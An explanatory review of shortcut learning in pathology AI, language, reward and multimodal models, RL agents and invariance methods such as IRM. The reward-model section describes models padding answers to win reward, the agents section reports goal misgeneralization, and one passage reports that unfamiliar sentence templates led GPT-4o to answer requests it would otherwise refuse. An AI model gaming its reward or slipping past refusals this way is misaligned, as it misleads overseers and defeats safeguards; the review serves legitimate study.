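Doctors choose some cancer drugs based on a *biomarker*, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratory tests for biomarkers take time and money, but almost every patient already has a stained slide of tumour tissue, so researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the slide. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026) reviews 110 studies in those cancers alone.

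Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick tested leading methods of this kind in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). Their data covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). They first found that many biomarkers tend to occur together, while others tend to exclude each other.

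The main example is BRAF, a gene mutated in some colorectal cancers. BRAF mutations often accompany *microsatellite instability* (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network that has learned to recognize MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations quite well without learning anything about BRAF.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI. Half of those have a BRAF mutation, as do 40 of the other 800. A model that detects MSI alone will flag 100 of the 140 mutated tumours and 100 of the 860 others, which gives an AUROC of 80%. Among tumours with MSI, it gives every tumour the same score, so its AUROC is 50%. The same happens among tumours without MSI.

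Dawood and colleagues made this kind of comparison, called *stratification*, on real models. They divided patients by a related biomarker, by tumour grade (a pathologist's judgment of how abnormal the cells look) or by total number of mutations, and found that performance often fell substantially within the subgroups. In colorectal cancer, for example, models that predicted MSI did worse within subgroups of patients who shared other linked molecular features. The researchers also used permutation tests, which shuffle part of the data and compare the new result with the original.

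Confusing two biomarkers matters because they can require different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes a warning from the paper that a model that can't distinguish MSI from BRAF may lead to the wrong choice of drug even if its overall AUROC is high.

For some prediction tasks, the networks scored just over 80% and tumor grade alone scored about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). The announcement calls these "accuracy scores". If they are AUROCs, for which guessing gives 50%, grade alone achieved about five sixths of the networks' improvement over guessing. Pathologists already record the grade from the same slide. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model that adds no information beyond the grade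 has only automated a shortcut.

A drop within subgroups is weaker evidence when the subgroup variable is an effect of the biomarker. MSI arises because cells fail to repair certain copying errors, so it raises the total number of mutations. Comparing only patients with similar totals removes some of MSI's effect on the tumour, so even an ideal MSI detector might do worse. The same could be true of grade if a mutation makes the cells look more abnormal. The fever and infection example in the second section has the same problem. The drop is much harder to justify for BRAF and MSI, because doctors need to know which of the two a patient has.

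Dawood and colleagues suggest that the models could still be used for tasks such as triage and screening candidates for drug research, with a molecular test before any decision on treatment.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Large language models learn from far more varied data than a hospital could provide, but they may still depend on spurious features. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models use the grammar of a question as a cue to its subject. They describe a sentence by its *syntactic template*, the sequence of its parts of speech. For example, the template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, name, verb. If most geography questions in training have this form, a model might respond to the form and neglect the words.

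Three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, were fine-tuned on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia, with a different template for each kind of fact. The models were then tested on the same kinds of fact with the words changed, and again with a template borrowed from another subject. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with the usual template, followed by the accuracy with a borrowed one.

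| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words in the same template | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

In the first row, borrowing a template lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model lost the most. In the antonym row, reversing the meaning of some words hardly changed the answers, which shows that the models made little use of those words. In Shaib and colleagues' most striking example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the row for random words shows that this was the exception.

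The experiment shows convincingly that fine-tuning can tie a subject to a sentence pattern, but it is less clear that the pattern was spurious. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that one thing is associated with another. A film is associated with a genre, a director and a country, so the template was often the only sign of which one to name. A model that followed the template was using the best information available.

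Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on ordinary tasks. OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 85% of the time with synonyms in familiar templates, and 48% of the time in unfamiliar ones. When it judged whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%. The accuracy of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81% on the same task. Its results on tweets are erratic and all close to a multiple of one sixth or one ninth, which suggests that they average very few items. The researchers also report the effect in GPT-4o, and found that unfamiliar templates sometimes led GPT-4o and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

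For finished models, though, it may be impossible or impractical to determine exactly which templates were paired with which tasks in training, so the researchers inferred the pairings from how well a model did with each template. If the "familiar" templates are the ones on which a model already did well, it will probably do worse on the rest, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Three ways of fine-tuning

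Developers usually adapt a language model in several stages, and a spurious feature can enter at any of them. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three common methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) gives it pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
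- *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad, without pairing them.

The researchers planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one version, the good answers to questions about a document always contained a date and the bad ones never did. In another, the solutions to arithmetic problems always lay between 1 and 5. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine such datasets, using three methods and both percentages, and tested the resulting 162 models on broader data.

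Accuracy often fell as the share of spurious data rose, but not always. It fell most steeply, as the share went from 10% to 90%, on a dataset in which every good answer to a document question was "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose slightly, and DPO and KTO did better than SFT at both shares. In the document tasks with a planted word or date, SFT scored about 40–48%, while DPO and KTO scored about 30–34%. On two of the three instruction-following tasks, nearly every model scored too low for a useful comparison.

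The planted date plays a different role in SFT than in DPO and KTO, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. DPO and KTO train on both good and bad answers, and the date distinguishes the two. SFT trains only on good answers, so the model can learn to add dates but not that a date marks an answer as good. This may partly explain why SFT did better on those tasks, although Shuieh and colleagues suggest instead that copying whole answers teaches the model to use the document.

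Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of reliance on the planted pattern. A model that adds a pointless date to every answer has learned the pattern, but a judge may still mark its answers as correct. Counting the dates would measure reliance more directly. There was also no baseline model trained without spurious data, so a higher score can mean that a method suits the task better, with or without the planted pattern.

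### Length and style in reward models

Some training methods use a separate *reward model*, which scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer a to b is

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} .$$

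Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs. A reward model that used only length would best fit these preferences by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(65/35), or about 0.62. Part of the preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But padding doesn't improve an answer, so a model that rewards it has learned a shortcut.

In the earlier examples, the shift occurred when somebody took the model to a new hospital. Here training itself causes the shift. The language model learns whatever raises its score, and adding words is easier than answering correctly. As its answers grow longer, length becomes a weaker sign of quality. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training taught models only to write longer answers. In one such paper, *A Long Way to Go* (first released in 2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced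 the reward model with a reward for length alone and still reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward training. This also points to a flaw in the evaluations, which evidently favoured length too.

*RM-Bench*, presented at a conference in 2025, separates style from correctness. Each question has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both written in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and lists. In the conflicting cases, the correct answer has the plainer style, so style points to the wrong answer. The leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6% on these cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

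In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues report that biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data was enough to give it a strong preference for a format. The remaining training pairs do little to counter that preference if few of them compare a response that uses the format with one that doesn't.

### Shortcuts in multimodal models

A multimodal model takes images and text together, so a user can show it a skin lesion and ask whether it is malignant. Nobody has to train the model on lesions first, which removes the hospital's training set as a source of shortcuts but also leaves an auditor with no training set to examine.

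*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) follows up an odd result from earlier work on GPT-4o. The model classified lesions about equally well on lighter and darker skin when it received only the image and the question. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, it improved on darker skin and got worse on lighter skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model, behaved similarly. The parameters were the same with and without the examples, so changing the prompt alone can change a model's relative accuracy on two groups of patients.

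To find out what such a model responds to, they use a second model that matches images with words. It rates how strongly each test image fits each of some 20,000 words. For every word k, they find the direction v_k in the multimodal model's internal activations that best tracks those ratings. They then calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the score S for "malignant", averaged over N images with activations a_i:

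$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\langle \nabla S(a_i),\,v_k\big\rangle .$$

A large ψ_k suggests that the concept influences the model's answer. A correlation between the model's answers and what is in the images would not show this. If pneumonia patients at the auditor's hospital usually have a certain marker in their X-rays, the marker will correlate with the model's pneumonia diagnoses even if the model ignores it.

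Janizek and colleagues tested the difference with artificial pictures. They trained OpenFlamingo-4B so that a feature made it less likely to predict a label, then audited it on pictures in which that feature was positively correlated with the label. Their method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations alone. Janizek and colleagues' method failed on features of position, such as left or right, so it could not have found the rule that Geirhos and colleagues' network used to tell stars from moons.

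For skin lesions, the method identifies candidate features, and the researchers confirmed some of them by editing the images. They could use the method only on open models because its calculation needs access to a model's internals. It is still a guess that GPT-4o uses the same features as the open models that resemble it.

### Where scale and broader data have helped

Broader data have helped most clearly in image recognition. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images and lost much less accuracy than earlier networks when the style or source of the pictures changed. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) tested CLIP models on pictures of animals and found that they still did markedly worse when the background was uncommon for the animal. On those pictures, they depended on the background more than ordinary ImageNet networks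 did, perhaps because web pictures have recurring patterns of their own. Larger CLIP models and better-quality data reduced the effect.

The evidence from language models is mixed. RoBERTa, which was trained on much more text than BERT, relied on fewer of the suspicious patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. The larger OLMo-2 models performed much better on paraphrases but no better on borrowed templates. Shuieh and colleagues thought their larger models might be more robust but called the evidence inconclusive.

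A million more negative X-rays from the NIH would not have helped DeGrave and colleagues' models, because every one would have carried the same sign of its origin. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) likewise warns that adding data does not necessarily help. Data in which the cue does not predict the label, such as X-rays of sick and healthy patients from the same machine, does seem to help. A huge collection from the web contains many pictures of cows on beaches, but perhaps very few X-rays in which one hospital's left-right markers appear without the diagnosis they usually accompany. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can bring a shortcut back, as it did in OLMo-2.

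The language and multimodal results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the studies don't show whether newer models do better or worse.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The models discussed so far give answers. An agent takes a series of actions, so a spurious feature can affect where it ends up.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something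 other than what the designers rewarded.

The coin corresponds to the core feature, and the end of the level corresponds to the spurious one. The two always coincided in training, so pursuing the coin earned no more reward than pursuing the end of the level. The position was also easy to use, because running right is a good move from almost any point in any level.

The analogy is loose, partly because no one labels each action as right or wrong; the agent gets a reward at the end and has to work out which actions earned it. More importantly, the experiment changes the core feature, whereas putting a cow on sand changes only the background and so leaves the label the same. When the coin moves and the end of the level stays where it was, the best action changes too. For example, the character should turn round if the coin is now behind it. The rule that touching the coin earns the reward stays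 the same. The photographic equivalent would be a classifier that still predicts "cow" when a camel replaces the cow on the same grass.

The behaviour also doesn't show that the agent has a "goal". An agent that has learned to keep moving right will behave identically in most levels to one that has learned to reach the end wall, even though only the second has anything like a destination.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels. In image classifiers too, a few conflicting cases can make a large difference if the model can't memorize them. With so many different levels, memorizing the exceptions is presumably harder than learning to look for the coin.

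*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini and colleagues, 2023) later examined a network from the same study, which had been trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, although the agent often went to the corner instead. By changing the values in those channels, they could partly steer the agent to other places. The network had learned the core feature, the cheese's location, and used it in some situations, so its failure was not caused by an inability to detect the cheese.

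*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025) shows that training for the best average reward can still produce the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, because doing badly on a few levels barely lowers the average. Training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result was more robust, though it did not always prevent the failure in their experiments.

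## Whether a model should ignore spurious features

A pneumonia model that ignores which hospital an X-ray came from cannot be misled by differences between hospitals, but it also loses information about how common the disease is at each one. Researchers disagree about whether the protection is worth the lost information.

The case for ignoring spurious features is an argument with four premises:

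1. The relation between the core features and the label is the same in every environment.
2. The relation between the spurious features and the label varies.
3. The training environments differ enough to reveal which features are which.
4. A learning method can find the stable relation and use nothing else.

If all this is true, the resulting predictor has the best guarantee in the worst environment.

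### An example in which the argument works

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with one cause of the label, x₁, and one effect of it, x₂:

$$x_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + N(0,1).$$

N(0, σ²) is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A linear regression on both features gives

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2 ,$$

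so the weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. A regression on x₁ alone gives ŷ = x₁ in both.

The unstable feature, x₂, is very useful as long as the data distribution stays the same. At σ² = 10, the average squared error is 0.91 with both features and 10 with x₁ alone. But if x₂ comes from an instrument that breaks and always reads 0, the error of the rule fitted to both features rises to 18.3, while the error of ŷ = x₁ stays at 10. If the instrument sticks at a million instead, the error of the two-feature rule is enormous.

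Arjovsky and colleagues allow x₁ and x₂ to change by any amount, which makes ŷ = x₁ the only linear rule with a finite worst-case error. More generally, they state that a predictor is optimal in the worst case exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. This requires that the expected label given its causes never changes and the noise in the label stays bounded.

Ignoring x₂ to get this guarantee multiplies the error by 11 in an environment where x₂ still works. Ignoring it is also the best worst-case rule only if the spurious relation can weaken a lot or reverse. If the relation could only weaken a little, the best worst-case rule would still use x₂, just as the background in the earlier cow example was worth using until its hit rate fell below 85%.

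### Two ways to search for the stable relation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the argument into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, fits a regression on different subsets of the features and tests, for each subset, whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It keeps the subsets that pass. If the label's causes have a stable relation to it, the true set of causes will be among the passing subsets with high probability. A feature that belongs to every passing subset is then a cause, with the same probability.

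The procedure also gives confidence intervals for the size of each causal effect. However, the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so 20 features give about a million subsets, and an image has far more than 20 pixels. The test can also be too strict. In the example above, it would reject x₁ itself, because the errors of ŷ = x₁ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

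*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops the requirement that the errors look alike. It requires only that the best predictor be the same everywhere. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

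$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

So a single classifier has to be the best possible one in each environment separately, given the features that Φ provides. This is hard to solve, because every constraint contains a minimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1 and add a penalty:

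$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2 \Big].$$

The derivative is zero in an environment if multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would not lower the loss there.

In Coloured MNIST, the penalty can discourage the use of colour because the best size for a colour-based score differs between the training environments. Under logistic loss, the best size for a rule that uses only colour is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. For a rule that reads the digit perfectly, the best size is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both, so a score of that size has zero penalty.

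Which rule is preferred then depends on λ. If the colour rule uses a compromise score of 1.73, its total loss over the two environments is 0.28 lower than the digit rule's, but the penalty adds 0.015λ. The digit rule has the lower sum of loss and penalty only when λ is above about 19.

On the real coloured images, ordinary training produced a network that scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained with IRM instead, the training score fell by about 17 points to 70.8%, and the test score rose by about 50 points to 66.9%.

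### Whether causes are the stable features

The first two premises are empirical, and a developer might hope that they hold at least when the core features are causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several environments. For each one, they selected the features that causally influence the label, trained one set of models on those features and another on all the features, and tested both sets in a new environment.

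The models that used all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original environment and the new one. Nastl and Hardt found that the models that used only causal features lost at least as much accuracy in the new environment. Methods designed to learn causal relations did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the researchers' own selection. The findings held when the researchers allowed for the possibility that they had misclassified some variables. They advise training the best possible model on all available features.

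*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that these results refute the premises but not the inference. The relation between several of the causal features and the label changed between environments, while some of the non-causal features had a stable relation to the label. A model that uses all the features naturally does better under those conditions. The paper also criticizes Nastl and Hardt for not checking the stability of each feature before including it.

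This is logically correct, but if causes can be unstable and effects stable, a developer who knows that a feature is a cause still does not know whether to trust it in practice. The developer has to measure the feature's stability directly, which requires labelled data from several environments.

A better defence of causal predictors is that they are meant to do well in the *worst* environment. Nastl and Hardt used environments that happened to be in the data, which were not designed to make a spurious relation reverse. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example with the opposite outcome, predicting lung-cancer risk in an observational study and in a clinical trial, where the correlations among the features differ. The model without causal constraints had the lower error on data like its training data and the higher error after the shift. Because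 the example is invented, it shows only that this can happen, and the 16 real tasks are better evidence of how often it does, at least for tabular data.

Some methods use differences between environments to find causes in real data. A set covering machine builds a classifier from a few simple yes-or-no rules, and *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compares the ordinary version with one that looks for rules that hold across environments. On six datasets with Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes, the invariant version found more of the known causes than the ordinary one in four and tied in one. But finding more causes does not necessarily improve prediction, and the same paper notes that restricting a model to causal variables lowers its accuracy.

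### How many environments it takes

Even if the core relation is stable and the spurious ones are not, the spurious relations have to vary across the training environments for a model to tell them apart from the core one. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset would not help, because every relation is the same in both.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out how many environments are enough in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and the spurious features are normally distributed around y·μₑ, where the list of numbers μₑ differs between environments. The core features are also normally distributed around y times a mean, but that mean is the same in every environment. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the method, not from a small sample.

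If the model is linear and there are more training environments than spurious features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the core features. With as many environments as spurious features, or fewer, its solution relies on the spurious ones. The reason is that several unstable features can add up to something that looks stable. Take a weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights p. If every feature has variance 1, the best classifier multiplies this sum by

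$$\frac{2\,p\cdot\mu_e}{\lVert p\rVert^2} .$$

The sum therefore passes IRM's test if p·μₑ has the same nonzero value in every environment. This condition gives one equation in the weights for each environment after the first, so a solution normally exists when there are at least as many weights as environments.

For example, suppose there are two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the blueness of the sky. Their means are (3, 1) times the label in one country and (1, 3) times the label in another. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has a mean of 4 times the label in both countries. The sum predicts the label correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a core feature whose mean equals the label. Both satisfy IRM's constraint, and the sum has the lower loss. If both spurious features reverse their relation to the label in deployment, the sum is right only 0.2% of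 the time. A third training country with means of (2, 1) times the label would have shown that the sum is also unstable, because its mean there is 3 times the label instead of 4.

A photograph has many spurious features, but a developer with data from five hospitals has only five environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models also requires many environments. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, the theorem requires at least d − r + d/r environments, which is 100 for d = 100 and r = 10. They call this pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. But coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature, so two environments are already more than the number of spurious features. Success there is little evidence that two environments would be enough for images with hundreds of spurious features.

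Having enough environments may not be enough either, because it also matters how they differ. Vlontzos and colleagues compare IRM, invariant causal prediction and their own sensitivity ratio across three environments that shift the spurious features by different amounts. When the shifts are 1, −1 and 0, IRM and invariant causal prediction detect the spurious features, but the sensitivity ratio does not. The sensitivity ratio does detect them when the shifts are −1, 1 and 1, while IRM fails because it depends on the squares of the shifts, which are all equal. Developers can rarely choose how hospitals differ, so they have reason to try more than one method.

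### Whether training can find the stable relation

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more damaging result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They prove that a nonlinear predictor can come very close to minimizing IRM's penalized objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training data, yet still fail elsewhere. In any environment whose spurious features lie far enough from those in training, this predictor gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the spurious relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero.

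This is possible because the penalty depends only on what the predictor does where there are training data. A flexible model can rely on the core features there and on the spurious features everywhere else. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it, so it rules out a guarantee without showing how often IRM fails. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that they had no guarantee for the nonlinear case.

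The practical evidence is also discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper a year earlier, built DomainBed, a common test bed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, its performance was state of the art on all the datasets. They attribute earlier claims of progress partly to inconsistent comparisons, and argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

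IRM has this problem with λ. In coloured MNIST, validation on held-out images from the training environments would favour λ = 0, because colour improves accuracy there. Choosing a better value requires data in which colour and label are related differently, and the developer doesn't have such data.

Later comparisons look similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) used DomainBed's default settings to test methods on pictures in four styles (art, clip art, product shots and real photographs). Ordinary training averaged 60.6% accuracy and IRM averaged 58.0%. The best of the eleven methods compared reached 62.5%.

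These pictures are arguably a poor test of IRM, because clip art brings in features that photographs do not have, whereas IRM is meant for familiar features whose relation to the label has changed. Arjovsky and colleagues also expected ordinary training to do well when people label the images, because the right label for a given picture is then much the same everywhere. Neither point is evidence that IRM works on real images with changed correlations. IRM has clearly succeeded at finding stable relations in an artificial task that suits it, but has had little success elsewhere.

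### What a worst-case guarantee can cost

Even if a perfect method existed, its guarantee would concern only the worst environment. In the supplement to *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023) mention an extreme case in which the input is simply "label or spurious feature".

Suppose, for example, that half of all patients have an infection, and that patients cough if they have the infection, if they smoke, or both. The model's only input is whether the patient coughs. Smoking is the spurious feature, and the proportion of healthy patients who smoke varies from place to place. Coughing is an effect of infection, so the anti-causal condition from the second section requires that the prediction not depend on smoking among patients with the same diagnosis. Among healthy patients, only smokers cough, so the model has to make the same prediction with or without a cough, and it will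 be wrong for half of all patients.

But a patient who doesn't cough never has the infection, at any clinic. The rule "infected if coughing" is wrong only about healthy smokers, who are never more than half of the patients. It is never less accurate than the invariant predictor, and it is more accurate wherever at least one healthy patient doesn't smoke.

Cases like this arise when the label and the spurious feature affect the same part of the input. When the label affects only parts of the input that the spurious feature does not affect, the optimal worst-case predictor satisfies the anti-causal condition. Sun and colleagues think this is more plausible for rich inputs such as images and long texts.

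### Removing a feature when data are scarce

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label perfectly. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using a linear example with a single training case.

The label y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ depends on three core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so it contains no information that the core features lack. The training case is z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. As in the section on training, the model uses the smallest weights that fit the data.

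Without s, it puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and nothing on the other two features, which it has never seen vary. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. That fits just as well, and the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of 4. Substituting the formula for s turns this model's prediction into

$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3 .$$

| New case | Right answer | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
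|---|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z = (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z = (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The spurious feature happens to supply the right weight for z₂ and the wrong one for z₃. Removing it therefore hurts a group of people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group who differ mainly in z₃. If the two features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, removal lowers the average squared error only when the variance of z₂ is less than three times that of z₃. (The paper's prose swaps the two features at this point; the figures here follow from its table.)

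Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature s can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features, even when the data is balanced so that s and the label are unrelated in both training and test sets. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another. In an example with two spurious features, each had a weight of ⅔, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1.

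They then trained small neural networks on 1,000 CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of cases | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
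| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered average accuracy by one point, but the changes within groups ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 26. Worst-group accuracy greatly improved. The experiment only partly removed the feature, because any earrings were still visible in the portrait.

In one experiment on online comments, researchers replaced identity words with a neutral token before training a toxicity filter. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy changed most on comments containing the word "gay", rising by 19 points on the harmless ones and falling by 40 points on the toxic ones. The change helped people whom the old filter had wrongly censored and hurt the targets of abuse, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

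The loss of accuracy from removing a spurious feature seems to come largely from having few examples. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the feature shrank as the training set grew, because more data leave fewer directions in which the core features have never varied. Unlabelled data can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a model without the feature on those labels and the original 1,000. It scored 83.2%, almost as much as the model that used the earrings input. On the comments, the same procedure recovered only about half of the loss.

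### Keeping the feature and updating its meaning

A developer can also keep the spurious feature and correct for the change in its relation to the label, without using labels from deployment. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called test-time label-shift adaptation.

The cow example shows how unlabelled photographs can reveal a changed correlation. If the shape's hit rate is still 85% and the background's is now q, the two agree in a proportion

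$$a = 0.85\,q + 0.15\,(1-q)$$

of the photographs. Anybody can count how often they agree without knowing which animals the photographs show. In training, where q was 0.95, the proportion was 81.5%. If it is 22% in deployment, then q must be 0.1. The classifier can then treat grass as a sign of a camel, which raises its accuracy from 10% to 90%, five points above what the shape alone would give.

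The cues are harder to count in real images, and the method works in four steps. As before, y is the label and z is the spurious feature.

1. Train a model on labelled data to predict y and z together, so that it gives a probability for each group, such as "cow on sand". Adjust these probabilities on held-out data until they match the actual frequencies.
2. Record each group's share of the training data.
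3. Estimate the groups' shares in deployment. Start from the training shares, use them to compute the group probabilities for every unlabelled photograph, and take the averages as the new shares. Repeat until they stop changing.
4. Correct each prediction for the new shares, and add up the probabilities over z to get the probability of each label.

The correction, with "old" for training and "new" for deployment, is

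$$P_{\text{new}}(y,z\mid x)\ \propto\ P_{\text{old}}(y,z\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y,z)}{P_{\text{old}}(y,z)} .$$

In the cow example, the repeated averaging in step 3 lowers the estimate of q from 0.95 to 0.82, then 0.56, then 0.33, and eventually 0.10.

The method assumes a pure correlation shift, in which P(x|y,z) stays fixed. If that assumption is false, the correction can make predictions worse. Suppose the background is still right 95% of the time, but fog has reduced the shape's accuracy from 85% to 60%. Shape and background now agree in 59% of photographs, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.63 for q. The adapted classifier would switch to following the shape and be right 60% of the time, compared with 95% without the correction.

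Sun and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits and on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious feature was the patient's sex. They trained with a strong correlation between feature and label, then tested at 21 levels of correlation, from the same direction to a complete reversal. The ordinarily trained model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Predictors that approximately ignored the feature did about equally well throughout. The adapted model matched them when feature and label were unrelated, and did better when a correlation in either direction made the feature informative. Batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images were enough for this, and the larger batches gave results closer to those from the true shares.

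The advantage is smaller on standard benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, and a model trained on equal numbers of examples from each group serves as a proxy for an invariant predictor.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal groups | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| CelebA | 95.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 88.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

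The method beat ordinary training by two points on Waterbirds, the only dataset with a large shift of the kind it corrects. The mix of groups hardly changes in CelebA and MultiNLI, so there was little to correct. In CivilComments the most common group became even more common, which favoured ordinary training.

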